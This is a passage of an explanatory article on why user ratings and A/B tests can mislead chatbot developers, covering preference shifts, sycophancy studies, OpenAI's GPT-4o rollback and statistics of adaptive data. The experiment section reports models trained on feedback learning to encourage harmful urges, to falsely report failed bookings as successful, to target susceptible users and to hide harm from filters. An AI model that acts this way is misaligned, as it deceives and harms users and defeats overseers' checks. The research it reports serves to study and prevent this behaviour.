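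Sometimes no stable model exists. For example, people might enjoy a chatbot's jokes when they are rare and tire of them when they are common. If the model predicts a rating above ½ for jokes, the chatbot jokes constantly and the rating drops to 0. If the model predicts ½ or less, the chatbot jokes rarely and the rating is 1. A company that always retrains on the latest batch of ratings gets predictions that alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

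*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses an example with the same numbers. It proves that, however people respond, a company can still reach stability by picking at random among its successive models. The models must come from a "no-regret" method, meaning one whose average error ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. In the example, retraining on all the data so far is such a method, and its predictions hover around ½.

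These results make a runaway feedback loop less likely, but they don't imply that users benefit, because a loop can be stable once people have come to like what the chatbot gives them.

### Whose preferences should judge

If people's preferences change, someone has to decide which preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem for reinforcement learning. The standard model, a Markov decision process (MDP), has a single fixed reward function. The paper's Dynamic Reward MDP adds *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward function *R<sub>θ</sub>* depends on *θ*, and the system's actions can change *θ*. The same reply can therefore be worth different amounts to the same person at different times, partly because of earlier replies.

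In an invented example, Noor shows her short stories to a chatbot for two weeks. At first, she values a week of honest criticism at 2 and a week of praise at −1. But a week of praise changes her preferences, and from then on she values praise at 4 a week and criticism at −2. The chatbot can follow one of two policies, criticising in both weeks or praising in both.

| Whose preferences judge both weeks | Criticism | Praise |
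|---|---|---|
| Noor's at the start | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| Noor's in each week | 2 + 2 = 4 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Noor's at the end | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Criticism rates higher by Noor's earlier preferences, but praise rates higher by the preferences she ends up with. A company that compares ratings in the second week sees 4 for praise and 2 for criticism, and would probably release the version that praises. Criticism has the higher total after two weeks, but praise would lead by 7 to 6 after a third. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same pattern. A system shows conspiracy content to a man called Bob, who hates it at first but loves it once he has become a conspiracy theorist. From the third step on, his total rating is higher if the system converts him.

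The earlier preferences shouldn't always decide. Suppose the chatbot had persuaded Noor to take up running, which she disliked in the first week and loved in the second. The numbers could be identical, but most people would then trust her later judgement. The mathematics doesn't distinguish between corrupting someone's taste and educating it, a point Carroll and colleagues make about their own examples.

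"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of choosing which of a person's changing preferences should count, and finds problems with all of them. Training on human ratings is closest to using people's final preferences, since people rate a reply after it has affected them. This rewards a system for winning them over by any means that works. Using only their initial preferences can lock people into those preferences. A therapy chatbot that learned what a user wanted during a bad period might keep encouraging unhealthy thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question.

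The most cautious of the eight allows a policy only if it is at least as good as no chatbot by every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose having no chatbot is worth 0 to both the original and the changed Noor. Criticism fails because the changed Noor would give it −4, and praise fails because the original Noor would give it −2. Of the three options, only leaving her alone passes.

Measuring an outside outcome, such as whether a magazine accepts Noor's stories, avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how she feels about criticism. But if she writes purely for pleasure, only her own judgement matters, and evaluators still have to choose between her judgement before the chatbot changed her and her judgement afterwards.

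### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model would learn to do to earn good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. They chose four settings where they expected the model to behave badly.

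| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error in the booking tool | To say that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
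| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues saw the same with Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy and political settings, the model mostly gave people what they already wanted. The booking and advice settings are closer to changing the rater. The booking assistant gave users a false belief, and they rated it while they still held that belief. A real customer would discover the truth at the airport, long after rating the assistant. In the advice setting, the model changed what people did, and their actions affected their later ratings.

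In a further experiment on therapy-like talk, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while behaving properly with everyone else. If the share of good ratings from that 2% rose from 40% to 90%, the overall share would rise by only one percentage point, and the harm would look like a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't catch the problem either, as the model scored no differently on them than it had before training.

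The researchers tried two remedies:

- They mixed in safety examples, which did little to reduce the harm even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

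No real person gave any of this feedback, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their advice setting is unrealistic. But they argue that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that their result requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful replies. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct.

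This answer is fair but incomplete. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist and the model can identify them, but not how many there are or how well the other rewards in a commercial training run would limit the behaviour. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 was a real-world case, though far less dramatic.

### What people rate highly on Claude.ai

Researchers at Anthropic and their colleagues have since looked at real ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that risked "disempowering" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their moral judgement with the AI's, or leading them to hand over decisions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

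Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This was true for all three kinds of risk. The pattern was the same across topics, so the higher ratings aren't just a result of people rating more generously when they talk about relationships.

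The most informative conversations are those where the user showed some sign of having been affected, since a high risk of harm doesn't always lead to harm. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief also had an above-average share of thumbs-ups. The share was well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral judgement against their own values, because these users often expressed regret. A typical regret was sending a message that Claude had drafted. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that people notice, if they return to rate that conversation, but people with a new false belief usually haven't noticed anything wrong.

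In the conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. The risk usually grew as the conversation went on. A user who gives a thumbs-up at the end may no longer be judging by the beliefs they started with.

Sharma and colleagues didn't assign the risky replies at random, so their study can't establish that the replies changed anyone's ratings. The same person might have given a thumbs-up to a more careful answer, and people who trust Claude a lot may both ask it to run their lives and rate it generously. The researchers acknowledge these limits and are also cautious about interpreting a rise in risky conversations over the period. They suggest that people may have become more comfortable confiding in the chatbot, or that different people had started leaving ratings.

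The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies (best-of-*n* selection) to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much. This is better than one would expect from a model trained on raw thumbs-ups, but the reward model did not reliably discourage such replies.

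### Flattering advice in controlled experiments

Random assignment can show whether flattery changes both the person and the rating. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom most commenters on a Reddit forum had judged to be wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

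The table gives the effect of the flattering version in points on 1-to-7 scales (0 to 7 for trust), and the percentages show the change relative to the other version. The ratings of the chatbot come from a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which covers two of the three experiments.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (62%) | +1.03 (25%) |
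| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−28%) | −0.49 (−10%) |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 (9%) | +0.46 (9%) |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 (6%) | +0.43 (8%) |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 (6%) | +0.45 (9%) |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 (13%) | +0.61 (13%) |

The remaining experiment, with 801 people, showed similar effects on the measures in the first two rows (+1.55 and −1.04). The researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person, but this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

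A company that measured only quality, trust and willingness to return would prefer the flattering version on all three. It would not see that the same conversations had made people less willing to apologise, which harms someone who doesn't use the chatbot.

How serious this problem is depends on what the flattering chatbot is compared with. In the live chat, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Users may have rated the flattering chatbot higher partly because they disliked being criticised, and some of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing. The live chats were also about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes are clearer, at least for readers who trust the Reddit verdicts. Cheng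 and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

The experiments also don't show why people preferred the flattering replies. They may have liked hearing what they already believed, or the chatbot may have convinced them they were right, and they then credited it with being correct. Only the second explanation involves a change in the rater. Both probably happened, but the study can't separate them because participants rated the AI only once, after the chat. Detecting slower changes in taste, like Noor's, requires longer studies, such as a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI.

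### When users get better at asking

Users also change in ways that are good for them. They learn to mention their budget when they ask for a laptop recommendation, to paste in the full error message, and to ask for a source. The replies then become more useful and the ratings rise. If people learned these habits from using the chatbot, this is also an auto-induced shift. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be desirable. Their example is a warning system for drivers, whose crash forecasts turn out wrong because the warnings prevent the crashes.

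Better prompting causes an error in the accounts, because the company may give the credit to its latest model. Suppose the share of requests that get a useful answer rises from 60% in January to 75% in June, after the release of a new version. Suppose too that someone could try each version on each month's prompts:

| | January's prompts | June's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 70% |
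| New version | 66% | 75% |

The new version adds 6 percentage points on January's prompts and 5 on June's, so most of the 15-point rise comes from the users. A company can fill in the missing cells by running both versions on stored prompts and having someone judge the answers, though this works for single questions and not for long conversations.

Whether users' own improvement counts as part of the chatbot's effect depends on the comparison. If the alternative is having no chatbot, the skills people learned from using it are part of its effect on them. When a new version is compared with the old one, those skills count in its favour only if it taught them better than the old version did.

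Ratings can also understate an improvement. People who have learned to work around the old version's weaknesses may find that their tricks fail on the new one, so a better model can get worse ratings at first. How long people have been using the chatbot also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that people settle quickly into a way of writing to a chatbot, so most of their improvement may come in the first few sessions. A product that attracted many new users in January could then have better figures in March without any update, because fewer of its users are beginners.

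People also learn what not to ask. Someone who got two wrong answers about tax in January may ask only for recipes by June. The share of useful answers then goes up, even though the chatbot still hasn't helped with the person's tax return.

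## What A/B tests can and cannot show in a system that keeps learning

An A/B test avoids many of these errors because random assignment gives each group about the same mix of beginners, experienced users and people who have given up asking about tax. Both groups also use the chatbot in the same weeks, so if users generally get better at prompting, both averages rise. The difference between the averages is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new version's average effect, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeats of the test.

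An A/B test shows how a change affects only the outcome the company measures, during the period of the test, and only if users in one group don't affect the other group. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. At first, people search more because they have trouble finding what they want, but later they leave. A short A/B test would correctly show that worse results increase searches, and a company that wanted more searches would wrongly conclude that the change helped.

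### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data, and combined them in one model because each had looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that the changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Separate tests could easily miss a fault that came from the combination.

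The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts. The company then ran an A/B test with a small number of users that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices between replies, and usage. These users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy either. The company chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions.

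The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every chat. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Fortune pointed out that the update had conflicted with OpenAI's own published rule that the model should not flatter users.

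*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds details that the company's account leaves out. Four of them said the update, known internally as HH, was one of a handful of candidates in the A/B test. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the replies contained too much praise and too many attempts to prolong the conversation, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

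The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two replies, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*). People involved in the training said the method was known internally as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they were popular with users. Engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

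The A/B test probably worked, and people in it did give the new model better ratings. But the training had rewarded thumbs-ups, so we would expect better ratings whether or not the replies had become more useful. If the Journal's report is right, side-by-side choices were also used both to train the model and to test it. Neither report describes the daily return rate as a training signal, and it too was higher for the new model. But the flattery itself may have made people keener to return, as in the experiments on flattering advice.

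It is less clear why the test users liked a model that the public quickly complained about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. An average rating can also hide strong dislike among a minority of users. If a new version raises the ratings of 90% of users by 2 points and lowers those of the other 10% by 8, the average still rises by 1 point.

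The rollback shows another weakness of A/B tests. They usually compare a new version only with the one before it. OpenAI went back to an update from late March, known internally as GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If each version flatters people slightly more than the last, and users like each one slightly more, every version passes its test, even if the chatbot has become far more flattering than it was at the start.

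### How OpenAI has tested for sycophancy since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of prompts that resembled real traffic, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. OpenAI also scored a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paid users than with GPT-4o.

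This is a clear improvement on the April test, because the company was now checking for a specific fault that users might enjoy. The similar drops on fixed prompts and in real traffic also suggest that the model hadn't just learned to do well on the test set. But the sycophancy score had become an in-loop metric too. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader supplied the reward and measured the improvement. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that the grader detects and kept some that it misses. A sample of replies graded by people who had no part in the training would help settle this.

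Companies still face commercial pressure to measure approval. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Also in October, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

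More recently, offline and online tests have disagreed in the other direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy, but it includes tests for emotional reliance. It also describes a test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies about self-harm over long conversations. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled. OpenAI saw no such increase in its experiments with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

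There may be an innocent explanation. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. The new score was also still better than the 85.2% scored by the model released in May. But an A/B test is a poor way to detect rare failures. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations goes badly wrong with the old version, and the new one doubles that rate. With a million conversations in each group, the company can expect about 10 failures with the old version and 20 with the new one. Two equally safe versions would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time, so a typical result would not reach statistical significance. OpenAI gives no sample size for its online result, so it is hard to know how reassuring that result is.

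### When both versions learn from the same data

GPT-4o's A/B test compared models that OpenAI had finished training, but some systems keep learning while a test is running. GPT-5 has a component called a router that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as users' preferences and how often they switch models manually. If a company tests two routers at once and trains both on data from all users, each router will learn from the other's users.

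Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. The usual analysis of an A/B test assumes that a person's outcome depends only on which version that person gets. Here it also depends on the training data, and so on which versions everyone else gets. Let *Y*(*v*, *d*) be the average outcome with version *v* after it has learned from data *d*. The company wants to know the effect of a full rollout:

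*Y*(new, data from the new version) − *Y*(old, data from the old version).

With shared data, the test instead gives the difference in means:

*Y*(new, mixed data) − *Y*(old, mixed data).

Suppose the old version of a support bot solves a share of 0.60 of customers' problems when everybody uses it, and a new version would solve 0.70. The new one asks customers what they have already tried. This makes its replies slightly better, which is worth 0.03, and its logs much more informative, which is worth another 0.07 once the bot has trained on them. Now a company gives each version to half its customers and trains both on the pooled logs. Only half the data is of the better kind, so each version gets half the benefit:

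- The new version solves 0.63 + 0.035 = 0.665.
- The old version solves 0.60 + 0.035 = 0.635.

The test shows a gap of 0.03, but the true gap is 0.10. Adding more customers would not correct this, because both versions would still learn from the same logs. The error can also favour the new version. If the old version collects better data, the new one learns from that data during the test but stops receiving it after replacing the old one.

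A company can prevent this interference by freezing both versions during the test, as in Meta's week-long comparisons of finished models. But if the two versions start from the same data, a frozen test also gives 0.03, because it measures the difference in their current replies and leaves out what each would later learn. Freezing removes the feedback loop within each version as well as the loops between versions. Brennan and colleagues argue that an A/B test should remove only the loops between versions and keep the loop within each one, because that loop will still exist after the rollout.

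The best field evidence comes from an experiment on a recommender system with millions of users. Whole countries, making up about a quarter of the traffic, were randomly assigned to a treatment that recommended more newly published content. Brennan and colleagues found that people in countries that kept the old algorithm also consumed more new content if their tastes overlapped strongly with those of people in the treated countries. One would expect this if the old algorithm had learned from the treated users which new items were good. In the treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference.

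The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is not fully rigorous, because it compares countries before and during the experiment. Countries with similar tastes often share a language, so people may have sent each other links across borders. Still, the pattern fits the theory well, and the mechanism requires only that the versions train on each other's data.

### How a test can pick the wrong version

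An error in the size of an effect may not matter much to a company that just wants to know which version is better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) therefore examines when shared data makes the worse version look better. The paper studies bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among a few options when the best one isn't known in advance. They have to divide their choices between exploring, to learn about the options, and exploiting the option that has done best so far.

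A tutoring bot can explain a topic with worked examples, which help 70% of students, or with definitions, which help 60%. Neither version of the bot has these figures at the start. Version A usually picks the style with the better record so far, but for one student in ten it picks at random. Version B always picks the style with the better record.

If everyone uses A, it soon learns that worked examples are better, so it uses definitions for only 5% of students and helps 69.5% of students overall. If everyone uses B, its first few worked examples might fail by chance, and it might never try them again. If that happens 30% of the time, B helps 67% of students on average, 2.5 points less than A.

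In a test with shared data, B learns from A's experiments that worked examples are the better style. It then uses them for all its users and helps 70%, while A still helps 69.5%. B appears better by half a percentage point because A keeps trying the worse style on some of its users, and B uses the results without having to do the same.

Li and colleagues prove that this can happen on a large scale. They measure an algorithm by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. When an algorithm like B runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, its regret stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive, while the other algorithm's regret keeps growing. The test therefore favours the worse algorithm. Shared data doesn't reverse the result when the worse algorithm is worse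 because it explores too much.

The proofs concern simple algorithms that choose among a fixed set of options and update after every user. A language model has far more possible replies, and companies usually retrain it in large batches. But the lesson probably carries over to chatbots, because a version that asks unusual questions or tries new kinds of explanation produces information that a more cautious version can use. A company that picks the cautious version may not notice any loss at first, since it keeps the data from both. The loss would appear when users bring up a new subject and the company is no longer trying both styles.

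As a check, Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving the apparent winner to more users and watching the average across all users. If the average falls, the test may have picked the wrong version. This check adds little work, because companies often increase traffic in steps anyway. In the tutoring example, however, the average might not fall until late in the process, since even a small group on A could supply enough experiments for everyone. The average can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as the start of the school holidays.

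### Separate data or separate groups

A more direct remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users. In the support example, the new version then learns from its own informative logs, but it gets only half as many as it would after a full rollout. If half the data brings half the benefit, its solve rate is 0.63 + 0.035 = 0.665. The old version's solve rate is 0.60, so the measured gap is 0.065, which is closer to the full-rollout gap of 0.10 but still too small.

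Keeping each version's data separate is also expensive, because the company has to train and store two models for each test and may be running many tests at once. Separation also puts versions that need a lot of data at a disadvantage, especially if the new version gets only 5% of the traffic. One solution is to compare two groups of equal size and leave out all other users, so that both versions at least learn from the same amount of data.

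Another option is cluster randomisation, in which the company groups users so that the chatbot serving each user learns mostly from that user's own group, then randomly assigns each group to a version. Suppose 80% of the relevant data for each user comes from their own group and the rest comes from other groups, half of which have the new version. The new version then gets 90% of the benefit of better data and has a solve rate of 0.693, while the old one gets 10% and has a solve rate of 0.607. The measured gap is 0.086.

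| Design | Measured gap (true gap 0.10) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assignment, pooled data | 0.03 | Each version learns from the other's users |
| Individual assignment, separate data | 0.065 | Less data for each version, and two models to train |
| Assignment by group, pooled data | 0.086 | A less precise estimate |

The ranking depends on how much of the relevant data comes from a customer's own group. If only half did, assignment by group would also give 0.065. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that assignment by group reduced the bias less than separate data did, but did not add error from having less data.

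Randomizing groups instead of individuals can greatly reduce precision because people in a group resemble each other. With *m* people in each group and a correlation of *ρ* between the outcomes of two people in the same group, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large as with individual assignment. For 20 groups of 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about 11 times as large, so the 20,000 people give about as precise an estimate as 1,800 people assigned individually.

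Groups may also work less well for chatbots than for recommenders. What people watch in Spain has little influence on what a recommender should offer in Japan. But if a reward model learns from Spanish users that warm replies get more thumbs-ups, it may make the chatbot warmer in Japan too. For a chatbot with one model retrained on everybody's ratings, separate data is probably safer, despite the expense.

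Companies can also switch all users between versions, for example alternating weekly, so that only one version runs at a time. Li and colleagues warn that the effects of one period can carry over into the next. A student who learned algebra from the old version in the first week will still know it in the second, and the company may credit the new version. The training data from the first week will also remain, unless the company deletes it or keeps it separate.

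### Novelty and learning

Even when the two groups don't affect each other, a short test may measure users' behavior at an unusual time. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

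*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a study of experiments at Microsoft, distinguishes two patterns. A novelty effect is interest in something new that fades, as when people try out a chatbot's new voice for a week. A primacy effect is use that grows as people adjust to a change. A one-week test would overstate the long-term effect in the first case and understate it in the second. Fading interest is a concern for chatbots because the appeal of a relationship-seeking AI fell over four weeks in one randomised trial.

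The Microsoft study estimates such learning by comparing the gap between the groups at different times. If the new version leads by 5 points in the first week and by 3 in the fourth, the estimate is 3 − 5 = −2 points. A company can do this with almost any test it has already run. But the gap can also shrink for other reasons. A tutoring bot's new quiz feature might help most just before exams, so its lead could shrink afterward even if students' attitude to it never changed.

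In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google engineers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people who see many bad adverts learn to ignore adverts altogether. Changes in users were small compared with the immediate effect of a new ad system, and that effect varied with the season and with other updates. The engineers found it practically impossible to adjust for this statistically, so they changed the experiment.

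### Giving both groups the same version afterwards

Their method has three stages:

1. In a pre-period, both groups get the same version, to check that they behave alike.
2. For several months, one group gets the new version and the other keeps the old one. Nobody changes groups.
3. In a post-period, both groups get the same version again.

Since both groups now get the same treatment, any difference between them beyond chance must come from what they experienced in the second stage. With chatbots, the method could separate the effect of better replies from the effect of changes in the people who rate them. Suppose after three months the group with the new version gives an average rating of 70 and the other group gives 60. Both groups then get the old version and give average ratings of 63 and 60, a 3-point gap that is due to a change in the users.

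The drawback is that the company learns nothing about this until the test is over. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a further group, which they drew afresh every day from people who normally had the old version. These people got the new version for one day. Comparing them with people who had used it for months gives a running measure of how users are changing. In the chatbot example, a daily group might give the new version 65:

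| | Users accustomed to the old version | Users accustomed to the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the old version | 60 | 63 |
| Rating of the new version | 65 | 70 |

The ordinary test compares only the 60 and the 70. The full table shows that people who aren't used to the new version rate it 5 points higher than the old one, and that months of use add another 5. A flattering chatbot might produce a different pattern. If people who were used to it gave the old version 57 instead of 63, their rating would be 3 points lower than the control group's for the same chatbot, which would be good evidence that flattery had changed their standards.

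After each of ten different changes to Google's ad system, people's readiness to click on adverts moved gradually towards a new level, following roughly the same exponential curve. If half of that shift takes four weeks, a one-week test captures only 16% of it, and a twelve-week test captures 88%. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked on drove the shift. Short tests had suggested that showing more adverts would bring in more money, but the long-term results led Google to halve the number of adverts in mobile search over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

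Each of these studies took about three months, so the engineers also built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures. They had few studies to fit the model to, and it didn't cover changes to the page's design, which they found much harder to predict. A chatbot company would have to build its own predictive model, and a new personality may be more like a redesign than a change in the number of adverts.

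If a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, two people using the same version in the post-period may get different replies because of what happened in the second stage. Their ratings could then differ even if the users themselves hadn't changed. The company can switch the memory off for both groups, but this may annoy people who relied on it. If the model is still learning, the company also has to freeze it for the post-period or train it on the same data for everyone.

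People may also react to the switch itself. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users told OpenAI they felt they had lost a friend. Such a user might give every reply a thumbs-down for a week out of annoyance, and an analyst could mistake this for a lasting change in taste. A longer post-period would help tell the two apart because the annoyance should fade, although a real change in taste may slowly fade as well.

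## Errors in statistics computed from adaptively collected data

Statisticians call data adaptively collected when earlier results influence what the system tries next. For example, a tutoring bot that stops using one way of explaining fractions after a few unlucky results also stops collecting the data that would have corrected its mistake. The usual formulas for averages and margins of error assume that earlier results have no such influence, so they can give misleading results for adaptively collected data, even if the company records every case and measures an outside outcome.

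### Why averages come out too low

Suppose the bot can explain fractions with a diagram or a story, and each helps exactly half of students. The bot tries each once, then gives a third student whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tied. There are four equally likely ways to start:

| Diagram's first result | Story's first result | Third student gets | Diagram's expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
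| Helps | Fails | Diagram | 0.75 |
| Fails | Helps | Story | 0 |
| Helps | Helps | Either, by coin toss | 0.875 |
| Fails | Fails | Either, by coin toss | 0.125 |

The average of the last column is 0.4375, although the true rate is 0.5, and the same is true of the story. When the diagram starts with a success, it tends to get another try, which pulls its average back towards 0.5, but when it starts with a failure, it tends not to get another try, so its average stays at 0.

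Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, work through almost the same example and prove that many common algorithms underestimate every option in this way, on average. The size of the error follows from a formula in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019):

bias = −cov(average result, number of tries) / expected number of tries.

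In the example, the covariance is 0.094 and the expected number of tries is 1.5, which gives −0.0625.

The error becomes small for an option that the system uses thousands of times. The 2017 paper simulated an algorithm that kept checking uncertain options. The bias in the estimate for the best option soon approached zero, but the other options could remain underestimated for a long time. A company that searches old logs for abandoned ideas worth reviving will therefore tend to underestimate them.

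### Why the winner looks too good

Companies often report only the option that did best, and its success rate tends to be too high rather than too low. This is called the winner's curse. In the example with three students, the higher of the two final success rates is 0.6875 on average, which is 0.1875 too high. This error is three times the size of the downward bias.

It also affects large tests. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a chatbot on a million prompts each, and users give hearts to 0.1% of replies, as in Meta's test. If the prompts are independent, chance alone gives each version's heart rate a standard deviation of

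√(0.001 × 0.999 / 1,000,000) = 0.0032 percentage points,

or 3.2% of the rate itself. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best version will show an expected lift of about 4.9% over a separate control group. None of the ten is any better than the control.

Stopping a test when the results look good also inflates the estimate. If an analyst keeps trying an explanation that works half the time and stops at the first success, the recorded success rate will average 69%. Shin and his co-authors call the 2017 paper misleading for practitioners because it covers only a fixed option at a fixed time. Someone who had read that adaptive data underestimate effects might trust the winning option's figures too much.

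The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new users and report only the second result. For the ten equal versions, the expected lift in the second test is zero.

### When confidence intervals fail

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Analysts usually calculate the interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works if the estimates from repeated studies would form a bell curve.

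Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, prove that the usual test for a difference between two options can fail when the options are equally good. They study algorithms that update after each batch of users. If one option is clearly better, the algorithm can identify it from large batches and divides later users in a predictable way. If the options are equal, the split in the second batch depends on chance results in the first. This split varies from one run to the next however large the batches are, so the estimated difference no longer follows a bell curve, and the usual test detects a nonexistent difference too often. A similar problem arises when the options are nearly equal, as two versions of a chatbot often are when they differ by only a small change.

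The paper's remedy is to analyse each batch separately. Within a batch, the chance of getting each option is already fixed, so ordinary statistics apply. The analyst divides each batch's estimated difference by its standard error, adds the results for all *T* batches and divides the total by √*T*. If four batches give 1.2, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.9, the combined score is 4.0/2 = 2.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.046.

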